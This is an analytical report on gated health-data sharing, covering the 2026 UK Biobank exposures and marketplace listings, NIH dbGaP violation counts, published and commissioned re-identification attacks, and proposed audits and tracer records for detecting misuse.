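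Removing a file does not delete the copies that other people have made. Some websites archive public code automatically, and UK Biobank had to get data removed from one of these archives too. The Oversight Committee's main remedy is to reduce the number of copies on researchers' own computers, so that researchers have fewer files they could upload by accident.

### How journalists found one volunteer's record

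On 14 March 2026 The Guardian published an investigation into the exposed data. A UK Biobank volunteer who had agreed to help gave a reporter their month and year of birth and details of one major operation. The reporter used these to find a matching set of hospital diagnoses in an exposed dataset.

A rough calculation shows why so little information can be enough. Suppose the dataset covers 400,000 people. UK Biobank's volunteers were aged 40 to 69 when they joined, so their birthdays fall in about 400 different months, and on average 1,000 people share each month and year of birth. If one in 50 of them has had a certain operation, 20 are left. If those operations are spread evenly over 20 years, or 240 months, the expected number who had theirs in any given month is:

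20 ÷ 240 ≈ 0.08

So if the volunteer is in the dataset and had the operation in a known month, there is only about an 8% chance that anyone else fits. Whoever finds the right record can read that person's other diagnoses. The more common the operation, the more candidates would remain.

As with a voice search, the match is much less certain if the attacker doesn't know whether the target took part. It would be far more reliable if the attacker knew about a second operation or had seen a social media post about the target volunteering for UK Biobank.

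### Whether the match counts as a failure

Collins told participants that there was no evidence of any of them "being unwillingly identified". He did not consider the journalists' match a failure of UK Biobank's approach to confidentiality, because the volunteer had chosen to share the details. He added that she planned to stay in the study. In June, the Oversight Committee said that UK Biobank knew of no case in which anyone had re-identified a participant without that person's active cooperation, and expressed this as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years.

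The volunteer's consent makes the test ethical, but it does little to show that the data were safe. Friends, relatives and colleagues often know when someone was born and when they had a major operation, and they could have found the same record without the volunteer's consent. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) argues that de-identification prevents only searches for "someone you don't know", and that anyone who knows something about a participant can read the rest of their record. This is a fair description of what the reporter did, but it is too sweeping as a general claim, since many facts fit hundreds of people and some participants have few hospital records.

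Rocher and Morley argue that UK Biobank has played down the exposure and that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Rocher adds that participants and the NHS were assured from 2006 to 2021 that UK Biobank would share only anonymised data. The Guardian's match is hard to reconcile with those assurances. UK Biobank now describes the data as de-identified or pseudonymised, which is more accurate.

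Collins is right that one successful match does not show how many participants an attacker could find. The volunteer cooperated and had had a major operation, so she may have been easier to find than most. UK Biobank also withholds exact dates of birth, rare occupations and the names of hospitals, and by default it blurs the faces in brain scans before researchers see them. Researchers have to ask for location data, which normally place a participant within a square kilometre, or within a square ten kilometres wide in sparsely populated areas. But researchers need dated diagnoses to study how diseases develop, and the reporter used that kind of information to make the match.

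The committee's rate of less than 1 in 500,000 is misleading because it includes only the cases UK Biobank has heard about. The committee was more cautious elsewhere in its report, where it found a lack of "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on re-identification and proposed commissioning a new study with other data holders. The study would consider what current AI models can do with rare diagnoses and social media posts. The committee also warned that a model trained on participants' data might reproduce that data.

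### The marketplace listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous person, presumably a researcher in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Over the next few days, staff found more than 160 listings by about 100 sellers that mentioned UK Biobank. The vast majority offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could get free. Three appeared to offer participant-level data.

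| Project linked to the listing | What the seller offered or showed | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Health records said to cover all 500,000 participants | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's account |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with the China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, and a screenshot of participants' data | None that accounts for the screenshot |
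| Tongji Hospital | Data including some health outcomes | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a researcher's account |

UK Biobank already paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, and had other checks for exposed data, but none of them detected the listings. The outside risk expert concluded that without the tip, UK Biobank might never have known about the sales. The company that runs the platform looks for unusual downloads only after they have happened.

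In two of the three cases, the vetting of the registered researcher seems to have worked as designed, but somebody else used the account. The platform has since added multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This helps against a stolen password, but a researcher who lends an account can also share the second code. An output check would have been more useful, because it applies to whoever is using the account.

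The first official account was incomplete. On 23 April, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, told MPs that this was "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation" and objected to the word "leak" (Hansard, 2026). By June, two hospitals had said that the people who exported the data were not registered to use it. Their institutions did have approval, but the agreement forbade exporting participant-level data regardless of approval.

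### How staff traced the data

UK Biobank could trace the data because each project receives its own set of participant codes. One volunteer might be 2481907 in a heart disease project and 5130662 in a dementia project, and staff can look up which project received a code. The charity also keeps a separate internal number for each participant, which it never gives to researchers.

A short list of codes is usually enough. Suppose there are 9 million possible seven-digit codes and each project uses 500,000 of them. A code from one project then has about a 1 in 18 chance of also appearing in another project's list. If a seller's screenshot shows ten codes, the chance that all ten appear in a particular wrong project's list is about:

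(1/18)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 3.6 trillion

Even with 4,000 projects to check, a false match would be extremely unlikely. Staff can also compare the ages, diagnoses and other values in each row with their own records.

For the Second Xiangya listing, staff posed as a buyer and the seller sent them screenshots. For the Tongji listing, UK Biobank's monitoring company obtained an extract of the dataset. The screenshots and the extract were each traced to a project, whose lead researcher then named or described a suspect.

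The method identifies which project the data leaked from but not who leaked it, and one project can involve several institutions. A seller who knew about the codes could also delete or replace them. UK Biobank might still recognise the measurements, but it might not be able to tell which project they leaked from, because several could have received the same ones. A holder of voice recordings could do the same by naming the files differently for each recipient, but a seller could easily rename them.

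The codes in the listing's screenshot came from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The project's lead researcher contacted the seller, examined the dataset on offer and reported that it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank asked for a copy and traced it to a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital with three other institutions. The seller might have had data from both projects or taken the screenshot from elsewhere. UK Biobank had no clear explanation when the committee reported.

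### What remains unverified

UK Biobank believes nobody bought data through the three listings. Murray told MPs that the vendor did not think there had been any purchases before the listings came down. But sellers cannot deliver data through Xianyu, and some listings mentioned a cloud storage service. A buyer and seller who met on Xianyu could have completed the deal elsewhere, so the lack of recorded purchases is fairly weak evidence that no data was sold. UK Biobank's belief covers only these listings, not any earlier sales or private copies.

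The contents are also uncertain. At least one listing claimed to include all 500,000 participants, but UK Biobank saw only samples of the data, and the listings soon disappeared. Murray said the datasets could include age, month and year of birth, lifestyle, mental health and test results. He also said it would be wrong to give a complete assurance that nobody could identify a participant from them.

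The explanations for the two borrowed accounts come from the hospitals' lead researchers. They may be true, but an institution that faces a ban has a reason to blame a student or a temporary worker. UK Biobank had little opportunity to check these accounts, or Tongji's statement that it had inspected all the devices the employee used and found no other copies. UK Biobank also does not know who the sellers were working with or who stood to benefit. It has platform logs going back to mid-2024, which might fill some of these gaps but may be incomplete.

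On 25 April, another anonymous person accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that sells data analysis and training, of using participant-level data without permission. UK Biobank could not conclusively link the sample it received to a project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University. It demanded that the university have the data removed and explain its relationship with the company.

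### Bans, closure and withdrawals

UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals. Murray described the first three bans as permanent, but according to the June report, UK Biobank might reconsider the bans on Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union once it finished investigating. Second Xiangya also had downloads from before the 2024 change, which its lead researcher has confirmed deleting. UK Biobank had previously suspended Yale University over a data breach, which Murray cited as evidence that the problem was not specific to one country.

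Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is looking into whether someone committed the offence of unlawfully obtaining or disclosing personal data. This is separate from its questions to UK Biobank about the charity's own conduct.

UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April at the government's request. It stopped analyses that were already running and emailed 28,582 researchers to say that it expected to restore access in early May, but the platform stayed closed well past then. The closure prevented further exports, but it also cut off thousands of researchers who had followed the rules, including those who had never downloaded any data.

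Participants waited longer for a direct message. UK Biobank had agreed with the government not to announce anything before Murray's statement to Parliament, so many participants first heard the news from the media. It emailed about 313,000 participants between 28 April and 1 May, and sent letters to another 112,000 by 7 May. The committee found that this took too long and that participants who first heard through the media were the most dissatisfied. It also criticised executives for waiting until 21 April, a week after the tip, to tell the full board.

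By 22 May, 276 participants had asked to withdraw. UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals, nine people had changed their minds and 109 cases were pending. Most of the 158 chose full withdrawal, which rules out any future use of their data. Earlier reporting about insurers had led to 31 confirmed withdrawals, and earlier reporting about researchers in China had led to 166.

The 158 who withdrew made up fewer than four in every 10,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact. This suggests that most participants still wanted the study to continue, or at least did not feel strongly enough to leave. It does not measure how many minded, because some who did may have stayed. The volunteer in The Guardian's investigation stayed because she valued the research, and others may have felt the same way. Withdrawing also does little to protect data that someone has already copied.

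### Reopening the platform

UK Biobank (2026) accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations. It agreed to set up a dedicated security team, commission an outside review of its systems, audit data deletion and tell a board committee about any incident within 24 hours. It also plans to be able to contact all participants on the same day.

In the summer, the charity announced that it would reopen the platform in phases from September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions. Outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, and the public bodies that supply health records must approve. Each project and its institution must also have completed the required training and annual reports, and deleted the data from projects that have ended.

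This last condition gives UK Biobank much more leverage over the 700 institutions that had not confirmed deletion, because a university with several active projects now has a good reason to find out what happened to an old copy. But like a ban, the condition has little effect on an institution that no longer needs the data. An institution that does want access can give a false or careless confirmation, so the charity will still need audits.

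According to UK Biobank's announcement, researchers will not be able to download any results at first. Downloads will resume once manual output checks are in place. UK Biobank aims to automate those checks in early 2027, although the detailed schedule in the Oversight Committee's report has the automated checker being completed between April and June. Researchers who publish participants' data with their code will face sanctions.

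The platform did not reopen in September as planned. In the middle of that month, users were still asking on UK Biobank's website when they could resume their work. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Caixin. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and national health data bodies. Caixin reported on 13 November that the platform would reopen in stages, with closer vetting of researchers and institutions and more active monitoring.

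By early December the reopening appeared to be close or already under way. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December "with the dataset reopening". A UK Biobank training officer is due to explain the stages of the reopening, and the session will also cover what users can take off the platform. Access depends on each institution's compliance, so some teams could regain it well before others.

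New data will take longer, with the next release due in the first half of 2027 according to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026). Records from family doctors will also have to wait for the new security measures. medConfidential objects to sharing those records for a reason that better security would not address. Its *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) argues that the NHS collected them under a promise to use them only for the pandemic.

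UK Biobank is also giving every project six extra months to make up for the closure. Researchers on the last projects with downloaded data had been due to finish and delete their copies by April 2027. If the extension also applies to those copies, some researchers could keep them until October 2027.

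## What the evidence shows about prevention

The most convincing evidence that gating works would come from an experiment in which a data holder randomly chose which of several similar datasets to gate, then looked for misuse without relying on users to admit it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, and it would be unethical to release recordings of patients' voices just to see what people do with them. Comparing existing open and gated datasets is a poor substitute, because holders tend to gate the data that could do the most harm.

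The experiment would have to be very large because serious misuse is probably rare. Suppose one in 1,000 recipients of open data misuses it, and gating access cuts this to one in 5,000. By the usual statistical standards, a holder would need about 15,000 recipients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, even if it caught every case of misuse. If it caught one case in ten, it would need about 150,000 in each group. Few voice datasets will ever have that many users.

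The available evidence is weaker. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of randomly chosen recipients | How often people break rules in ways that leave traces | Misses copies that people hide |
| Commissioned attacks | How easily an attacker can identify people in the data | Can't show how many users would try |
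| Counts of known violations | Violations that somebody noticed and reported | Nobody knows how many are missing |
| Published attacks | Whether an attack is possible | Researchers choose what to attack and what to publish |
| Interviews with users | Why people break the rules | Usually too few people to estimate a rate |

### NIH's record of violations

The best-known count of violations covers dbGaP, NIH's repository of genetic and health data. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports that by 1 July 2018 the agency had approved 42,292 requests for data and identified 38 violations, a rate of about 0.09%.

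That total includes very different events. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes each case in a few sentences. The table regroups the cases by who seems to have been mainly responsible, except for early publication, which has its own row.

| Source of the violation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People who submitted data | 7 | Including a participant who had withdrawn |
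| NIH's software, staff or committees | 12 | Recording a refusal as an approval |
| Recipients and their institutions | 14 | Doing research that NIH had not approved |
| Early publication | 5 | Presenting results before the original team's head start had ended |

According to NIH, the five cases of early publication did not affect participants' protection. They broke an embargo that protected the scientists who had collected the data.

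Only 14 of the 38 cases mainly concern data recipients, the people whom vetting and contracts are supposed to control. In seven, the recipient did research outside the approved project. In three, the recipient gave outsiders access to data: one used a data-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded the data, one posted information about participants on a public website, and one gave data to a journal that wanted them for peer review. The other four cases were an unapproved cloud upload, an unencrypted email between approved users, a download by someone who had changed universities without reapplying, and a security weakness that the institution fixed before anyone exploited it.

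None of the entries describes an attempt to re-identify a participant, which is mildly reassuring. But the entries on unapproved research are too short to show whether it harmed anyone. The wording "conducted research that was not stated in the Data Access Request" could describe a geneticist who studied a second disease without permission or one who compared the intelligence of racial groups.

Some of the submission errors affected participants more directly than most of the recipients' violations did. In one case, an investigator submitted data from 77 people who had not consented to broad sharing, and 64 approved users downloaded the dataset. Those users had done nothing wrong, so better vetting would not have helped, but NIH knew who they were and confirmed that they destroyed their copies. The episode counts as one violation, as does a conference talk given too early.

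Data submitters and NIH itself account for 19 of the 38 cases. This fits with *Review of Evidence Relating to Harms Resulting from Uses of Health and Biomedical Data*, which names maladministration as the most common cause of abuse. Stricter checks on applicants alone would leave much of this problem unaddressed.

The most recent count, which The New York Times took from government records in January 2026, is at least 63 incidents among more than 92,000 approvals. If the newspaper defined an incident the same way as the 2018 list, there were about 25 more incidents in roughly 50,000 more approvals, or 0.05%, a lower rate than before. But its definition may exclude early publication, and a lower rate could also mean that NIH was noticing a smaller share of incidents.

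### What the violation rate leaves out

NIH relies heavily on users and institutions to report their own violations. In several entries in its list of violations, a user or institution found the problem and told the agency. The only violation attributed to an audit was in NIH's own files, and no entry mentions an inspection of a recipient's computer.

If NIH detects one violation in ten, there were 380 violations in total rather than the 38 known, or 0.9% of approvals. But scaling up every category equally would be wrong. NIH can check its own software, and early publications are public. It is much harder for NIH to see what recipients do on their own computers, so the correction matters most for the 14 cases of that kind.

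| Share of recipients' violations that NIH detects | Actual number of violations | Share of approved requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 28 | 0.07% |
| 10% | 140 | 0.33% |
| 1% | 1,400 | 3.3% |

The published figures aren't enough to determine which row is closest to the truth. NIH probably hears about a larger share of accidents than of deliberate violations.

An earlier count from the same repository found a much higher rate of incidents. *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* describes the committee that controlled access to data from six genetic studies in dbGaP. The committee approved 749 of the 945 requests it received through 2011 and recorded eight incidents, none of which violated participants' confidentiality. That is 1.1% of approvals, about 12 times the rate for dbGaP as a whole. If all eight are on NIH's list, this committee accounted for about a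 fifth of the violations but less than 2% of the approvals.

The committee may have watched its users more closely, in which case other committees probably missed many breaches. It also counted any breach of any condition, and its users were among the first to work under the rules, so they may have made more mistakes. These explanations are hard to separate, but a twelvefold difference within one repository means that 0.09% isn't a reliable estimate of how often researchers break the rules.

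NIH's penalties may also discourage people from reporting themselves. One researcher realised that a project had gone beyond the approved request and contacted NIH. The agency suspended the researcher for three months, the same as several others who had done unapproved research. The user whose data reached three outsiders told NIH within 24 hours of finding out and still received six months. NIH may have had good reasons for each decision, but a scientist who read the list would find little sign that owning up leads to a lighter penalty. (The length of a suspension is a poor guide to harm, too. Three early publications or presentations each led to six months, while posting participants' information on a public website led to three.)

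Approved requests are also a poor denominator, because a project that uses several datasets can need several of them. The 42,292 requests therefore came from far fewer than 42,292 researchers. If the average researcher had ten approved requests, and each violation involved a different researcher, the 38 known cases would involve about 0.9% of researchers, compared with 0.09% of requests. Each approval also lasts a year or more, and several people may work under it.

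Interviews can help explain why violations happen, which counts of violations do not show. *Bodies of data* (Ossorio, 2011) examined how and why researchers fail to comply with the restrictions of one controlled-access process, and concluded that such access may not protect people in the way policymakers intended. According to the database Grantome, the pilot grant that lists the paper included plans for about 20 interviews with people who write data release policies, people who carry them out and researchers who work under them. With so few interviews, only some of them with researchers, Ossorio could find reasons for non-compliance but not how common it is. The project was also not designed to compare disclosures with and without gated access.

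For a voice dataset, even a perfect record would be weak evidence for many years. Suppose that a clinic has shared recordings with 300 approved users and knows of no violations. If the clinic would notice every violation, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%, because with a higher rate there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

If the clinic notices only one violation in ten, the same clean record is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 10%. Bridge2AI-Voice released its first version in 2025, so its users have also had little time to break the rules or get caught.

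### One leak among many recipients

A low rate per recipient can still add up to a high risk for participants, because a single leaked copy may contain everyone's data. If each of 1,000 recipients has a 0.1% chance of leaking the dataset, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

With 100 recipients it would be about 10%, and with 5,000 it would be more than 99%.

The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, meaning that one recipient's leak doesn't change the chance of another's. In practice, leaks may cluster because many recipients use the same cloud service or copy the same faulty script. In the most extreme case, either all 1,000 recipients leak the data or none do, and the chance of any leak is only 0.1%. Real datasets fall between that case and independence, probably much closer to independence, since most of the mistakes on NIH's list were each made by a single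 person or team.

The 0.1% is only an illustration, but NIH's list allows a rough check on it. Recipients let outsiders have data in three of the 42,292 approvals, or about one in 14,000. At that rate, a dataset with 1,000 recipients would have about a 7% chance of leaking. If NIH learned of only one such leak in ten, the chance would be about 51%. Whether a leak is more likely than not therefore depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows.

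This arithmetic suggests that gating has a modest benefit even if committees are poor judges of character. Reducing the number of recipients from 1,000 to 100 greatly reduces the chance of a leak, even if the 100 are no more careful than those excluded. A secure analysis environment with output checking reduces it further because most users never hold a copy. Excluding people at random would achieve the same reduction as careful vetting, so gating sacrifices a lot for this benefit if the other 900 would have done useful research.

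A leak leads to re-identification only if an outsider who finds the file tries to identify someone in it and succeeds. A leaked raw voice recording, though, may be enough to clone the voice even if nobody identifies the speaker.

### Who carries out the known attacks

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) is the most cited review of real re-identification attacks. El Emam and colleagues screened about 1,500 articles indexed before the end of October 2010 and kept only those in which someone had actually re-identified people. They found 14 attacks, six on health data and the rest on data such as film ratings, web searches and social networks.

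Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 re-identification attacks to demonstrate or measure a risk. Two others informed court cases, and journalists carried out the last. None of the attackers set out to exploit the people they identified.

On average, the attacks identified 26% of the records, or 34% for health data. These averages are close to meaningless because the 95% confidence interval for health data runs from 0 to 74%, and the individual results range from one person among 135,000 to 18 out of 20. Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that the holder had de-identified to a recognised standard. Of those two, the one on health data had a success rate of 0.013%.

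El Emam and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to judge how well de-identification works. That is a fair reading, though they had an interest in the subject. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics, and stated that all four authors consulted on de-identification.

*Re-Identification Attacks*, an update by Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary, found many more attacks but covered somewhat different ones. It counted 55 successful attacks in papers published up to 2014, of which 40 had appeared since 2009. More than half used global datasets such as social networks and search engines. The review included only successful attacks, so it can't provide a success rate. The increase may partly reflect growing academic interest in the subject. WhisperLab's *De-identification guideline* (2020) reviewed 60 cases and found that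 better methods might have prevented most of them.

These reviews offer limited evidence about voices, faces and genomes. El Emam and colleagues excluded genomic data, and Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary excluded genomes, fingerprints and images. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, whose search ran to November 2024, left out attacks on images and signals, a category that would include voice recordings. The low success rate of attacks on well de-identified hospital records therefore can't be assumed to apply to voice recordings.

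The known attackers also weren't typical recipients of gated data. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that most attacks on health data were by researchers using public datasets to prove a point. One test in the 2011 review used British survey data held under strict confidentiality conditions, but it was authorised, and the national statistics office checked the matches.

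The near absence of approved users from published re-identification attacks is very weak evidence that they behave well. A researcher who attacks a public dataset can publish the result and gain a reputation, but one who attacks gated data would have to admit to breaking a contract in order to publish. Journals therefore mostly contain attacks that the attacker was free to describe, and we should expect few from approved users whether or not they ever try to identify people.

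Attackers with worse motives have even more reason to keep quiet. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote, which may not be true, about a banker who used loan applications to find out which borrowers were in a cancer registry. Someone who did this would be unlikely to publish it in a journal.

### What commissioned attacks have found

Data holders can avoid some of this selection by paying people to attack their data and reporting the result whatever it is. In *Review of Commissioned Re-identification Attacks*, Branson, Good and colleagues summarise tests on data that the holders had de-identified to a known standard or guideline.

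The US health department commissioned a test in which a team compared 15,000 hospital admission records with 30,000 records from a marketing company, using age, sex, marital status and the first three digits of the ZIP code. Twenty patients appeared to match someone in the marketing data, but only two of the matches were correct, a success rate of 0.013% across the 15,000 hospital records.

Attackers do much better when they know that a particular person is in the data. Mark Elliot and colleagues simulated this situation with two British government surveys, trying to identify 50 people in each. For the Labour Force Survey, they correctly identified six people from information on the web, and 14 when they added a commercial database. For the Living Costs and Food Survey, they identified two people, and 18 when they used one extra column, a code for the type of neighbourhood.

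Eighteen volunteers from the statistical agency tested the 2011 census tables for England and Wales before publication. They made more than 50 claims to have identified someone or learned something about them, most of which were wrong. All but one of the claims concerned people the volunteers already knew, and those about relatives and household members were the most accurate. This fits the pattern in the voice experiments and the UK Biobank case, in which strangers struggle to identify people and acquaintances find it much easier.

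Commissioned attacks can also lead to safer data. When the British energy department tested a dataset on household energy use, officials nearly always looked for matches in public energy performance certificates. The department then removed or blurred the variables that came from those certificates. In a later test, postgraduate computing students failed to identify any household in the public version.

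But these tests measure the chance that an attack succeeds, while a gate is mostly supposed to reduce the chance that anyone attempts one. The testers had permission, so they had no reason to fear a ban or a lawsuit. A commissioned attack would test the gate itself only if the testers also had to get through it, for example by applying with a fake project or trying to smuggle recordings past an airlock.

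Secure environments may have been tested against attack less than the data inside them. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that the academic literature describes no further methods of attack for settings where users are vetted and can't link in other data. The controls may work, or few outsiders may have had the chance to test them.

*A decade of research on genetic privacy*, by Slobogin, Tellis and colleagues, summarises more than 60 articles from a research centre at Vanderbilt University and concludes that the risk of re-identification is real but that people often overstate it. In one of the studies, Weiyi Xia and colleagues modelled the risk for 329,084 people in the All of Us health study, assuming that the attacker knew the target had taken part. Even at the 95th percentile, the expected risk was below the threshold that US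 government agencies use. The risk was higher for some racial, ethnic and gender groups.

Another study at the centre used game theory to model an attacker who combines several databases. It found that most genomic data could be shared with little risk of re-identification, and suggested heavier penalties for breaches as one way to encourage sharing. Such models are useful for comparing policies, but they assume an attacker who weighs costs against benefits. They don't estimate how many real users are angry, careless or ideologically committed enough to ignore the penalty.

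### Deterrence, lack of interest or poor detection

Data holders are often reassured by how few cases of misuse they know about. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World*, which describes the access office of an international cancer genome project, reports that known cases of abuse had been rare and that scientists had resolved them quickly. Known cases may be rare because vetting and contracts deter misuse, or because misuse goes undetected.

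A count of known cases can't show which of these explanations is right. NIH would have recorded the same number of violations by recipients whether 0.033% of approvals led to a violation and it caught all of them, or 3.3% did and it caught one in a hundred.

Very few users may want to misuse the data in the first place. A scientist who studies the genetics of diabetes gains nothing by finding out which participant lives in Leeds. In that case gating would prevent little misuse, since most of the same people would have behaved well with open data. The 2011 review offers some support for this: if people were eager to re-identify strangers, we might expect more than six known attacks on health data by 2010, when some of the datasets were public and no contract prohibited re-identification. But secret attacks on public data would be at least as hard to detect as those on gated data, and holders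 usually don't publish their most sensitive records.

Most approved researchers don't re-identify anyone, I think because they have no interest in doing so. That explanation is much less convincing for other kinds of misuse. Doing an unapproved study can advance a scientist's career, and seven of the 14 recipients' cases at NIH involved unapproved studies. A company may have an even stronger motive to train a commercial voice model on recordings it received for research. The fact that most researchers don't re-identify anyone is therefore weak evidence that people will follow rules they have a reason to break.

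The known cases also suggest that detection of deliberate misuse is poor. A published paper revealed Bryan Pesta's misuse, an anonymous tip revealed the sale of UK Biobank data, and citations revealed the continued use of the withdrawn face datasets. In *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, Derrington blames the misuse of the American children's data on weak scrutiny of applications, too much reliance on good faith and slow responses to reported violations.

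The evidence that ordinary researchers comply is much better than the evidence that gated release stops people who have a strong motive and no need to publish. The recalls at NIH show that many users cooperate when asked. The few notorious cases are a biased sample, and careful data holders may catch others through internal checks without making them public.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

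Random audits would do the most to show how many violations go undetected. Suppose a data holder inspects the storage of 100 randomly chosen finished projects and finds that five still have data they should have deleted. The estimated violation rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. If the holder already knew about one of the five, its estimated detection rate is about 20%, although five cases are far too few for a precise figure. With several hundred audits, the holder could start to correct its count of known violations for the ones it missed.

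UK Biobank has agreed to audit whether recipients have deleted its data. The audit should include a small random sample of recipients as well as targeted checks on institutions that have ignored its reminders. The targeted checks are a sensible way to recover data, but on their own they would exaggerate the rate of non-compliance among recipients in general.

*It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) calls for audits as part of a system that assumes bad actors exist, because "good-faith compliance is not a security strategy". Audits are still best at finding carelessness, since an inspector will find a forgotten folder on a university server much more easily than a drive in someone's desk at home.

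Planting fictional participants in a dataset could catch some of the misuse that audits miss. The data holder adds a few to each recipient's copy, using different ones for each recipient. If one of these records turns up for sale, the holder knows which recipient's copy it came from. UK Biobank's project-specific codes already allow some of this tracing, but a seller can delete a code more easily than find a fictional person among thousands of real ones.

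For a voice dataset, the markers could be recordings by paid actors. The holder could give one actor a plausible public profile with an email address that nobody else uses, so that a message to that address would suggest that somebody had matched the voice to the profile. It could also test commercial voice models for signs of training on the actors' recordings. The holder would need to tell researchers that the dataset contains markers and make sure that these don't distort their results. Markers work best against bulk misuse, because a user who looks up a single person, such as an ex-spouse, will probably never access one.

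Anonymous surveys could reach violations that leave no trace, if people answer honestly. One method protects them with a coin toss. Each user privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means. If a share p of users have broken the agreement, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

0.5 + 0.5p

If 520 of 1,000 users answered "yes", the estimated share who broke the rules would be 4%. But the coin flips add so much noise that the true share could easily be anywhere from zero to about 10%. The method could detect widespread rule-breaking, but it couldn't measure a rate as low as the one NIH reports.

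NIH's list of violations contains no results from random deletion checks, markers or surveys. Unlike these methods, commissioned attacks have a substantial published record, mostly on census, survey and hospital data.

If audits and markers turned up very little misuse, poor detection would become a less likely explanation, but a holder still wouldn't know whether its rules had prevented misuse or its users had no interest in it. It could find out more by warning a random half of its approved users that it will inspect some users, then inspecting the same number in each half. If the warned users had deleted more of their old copies, the threat of inspection would have changed their behaviour. The experiment would be inexpensive and would expose nobody's data, but the data use agreement would need to give the holder a right to inspect.
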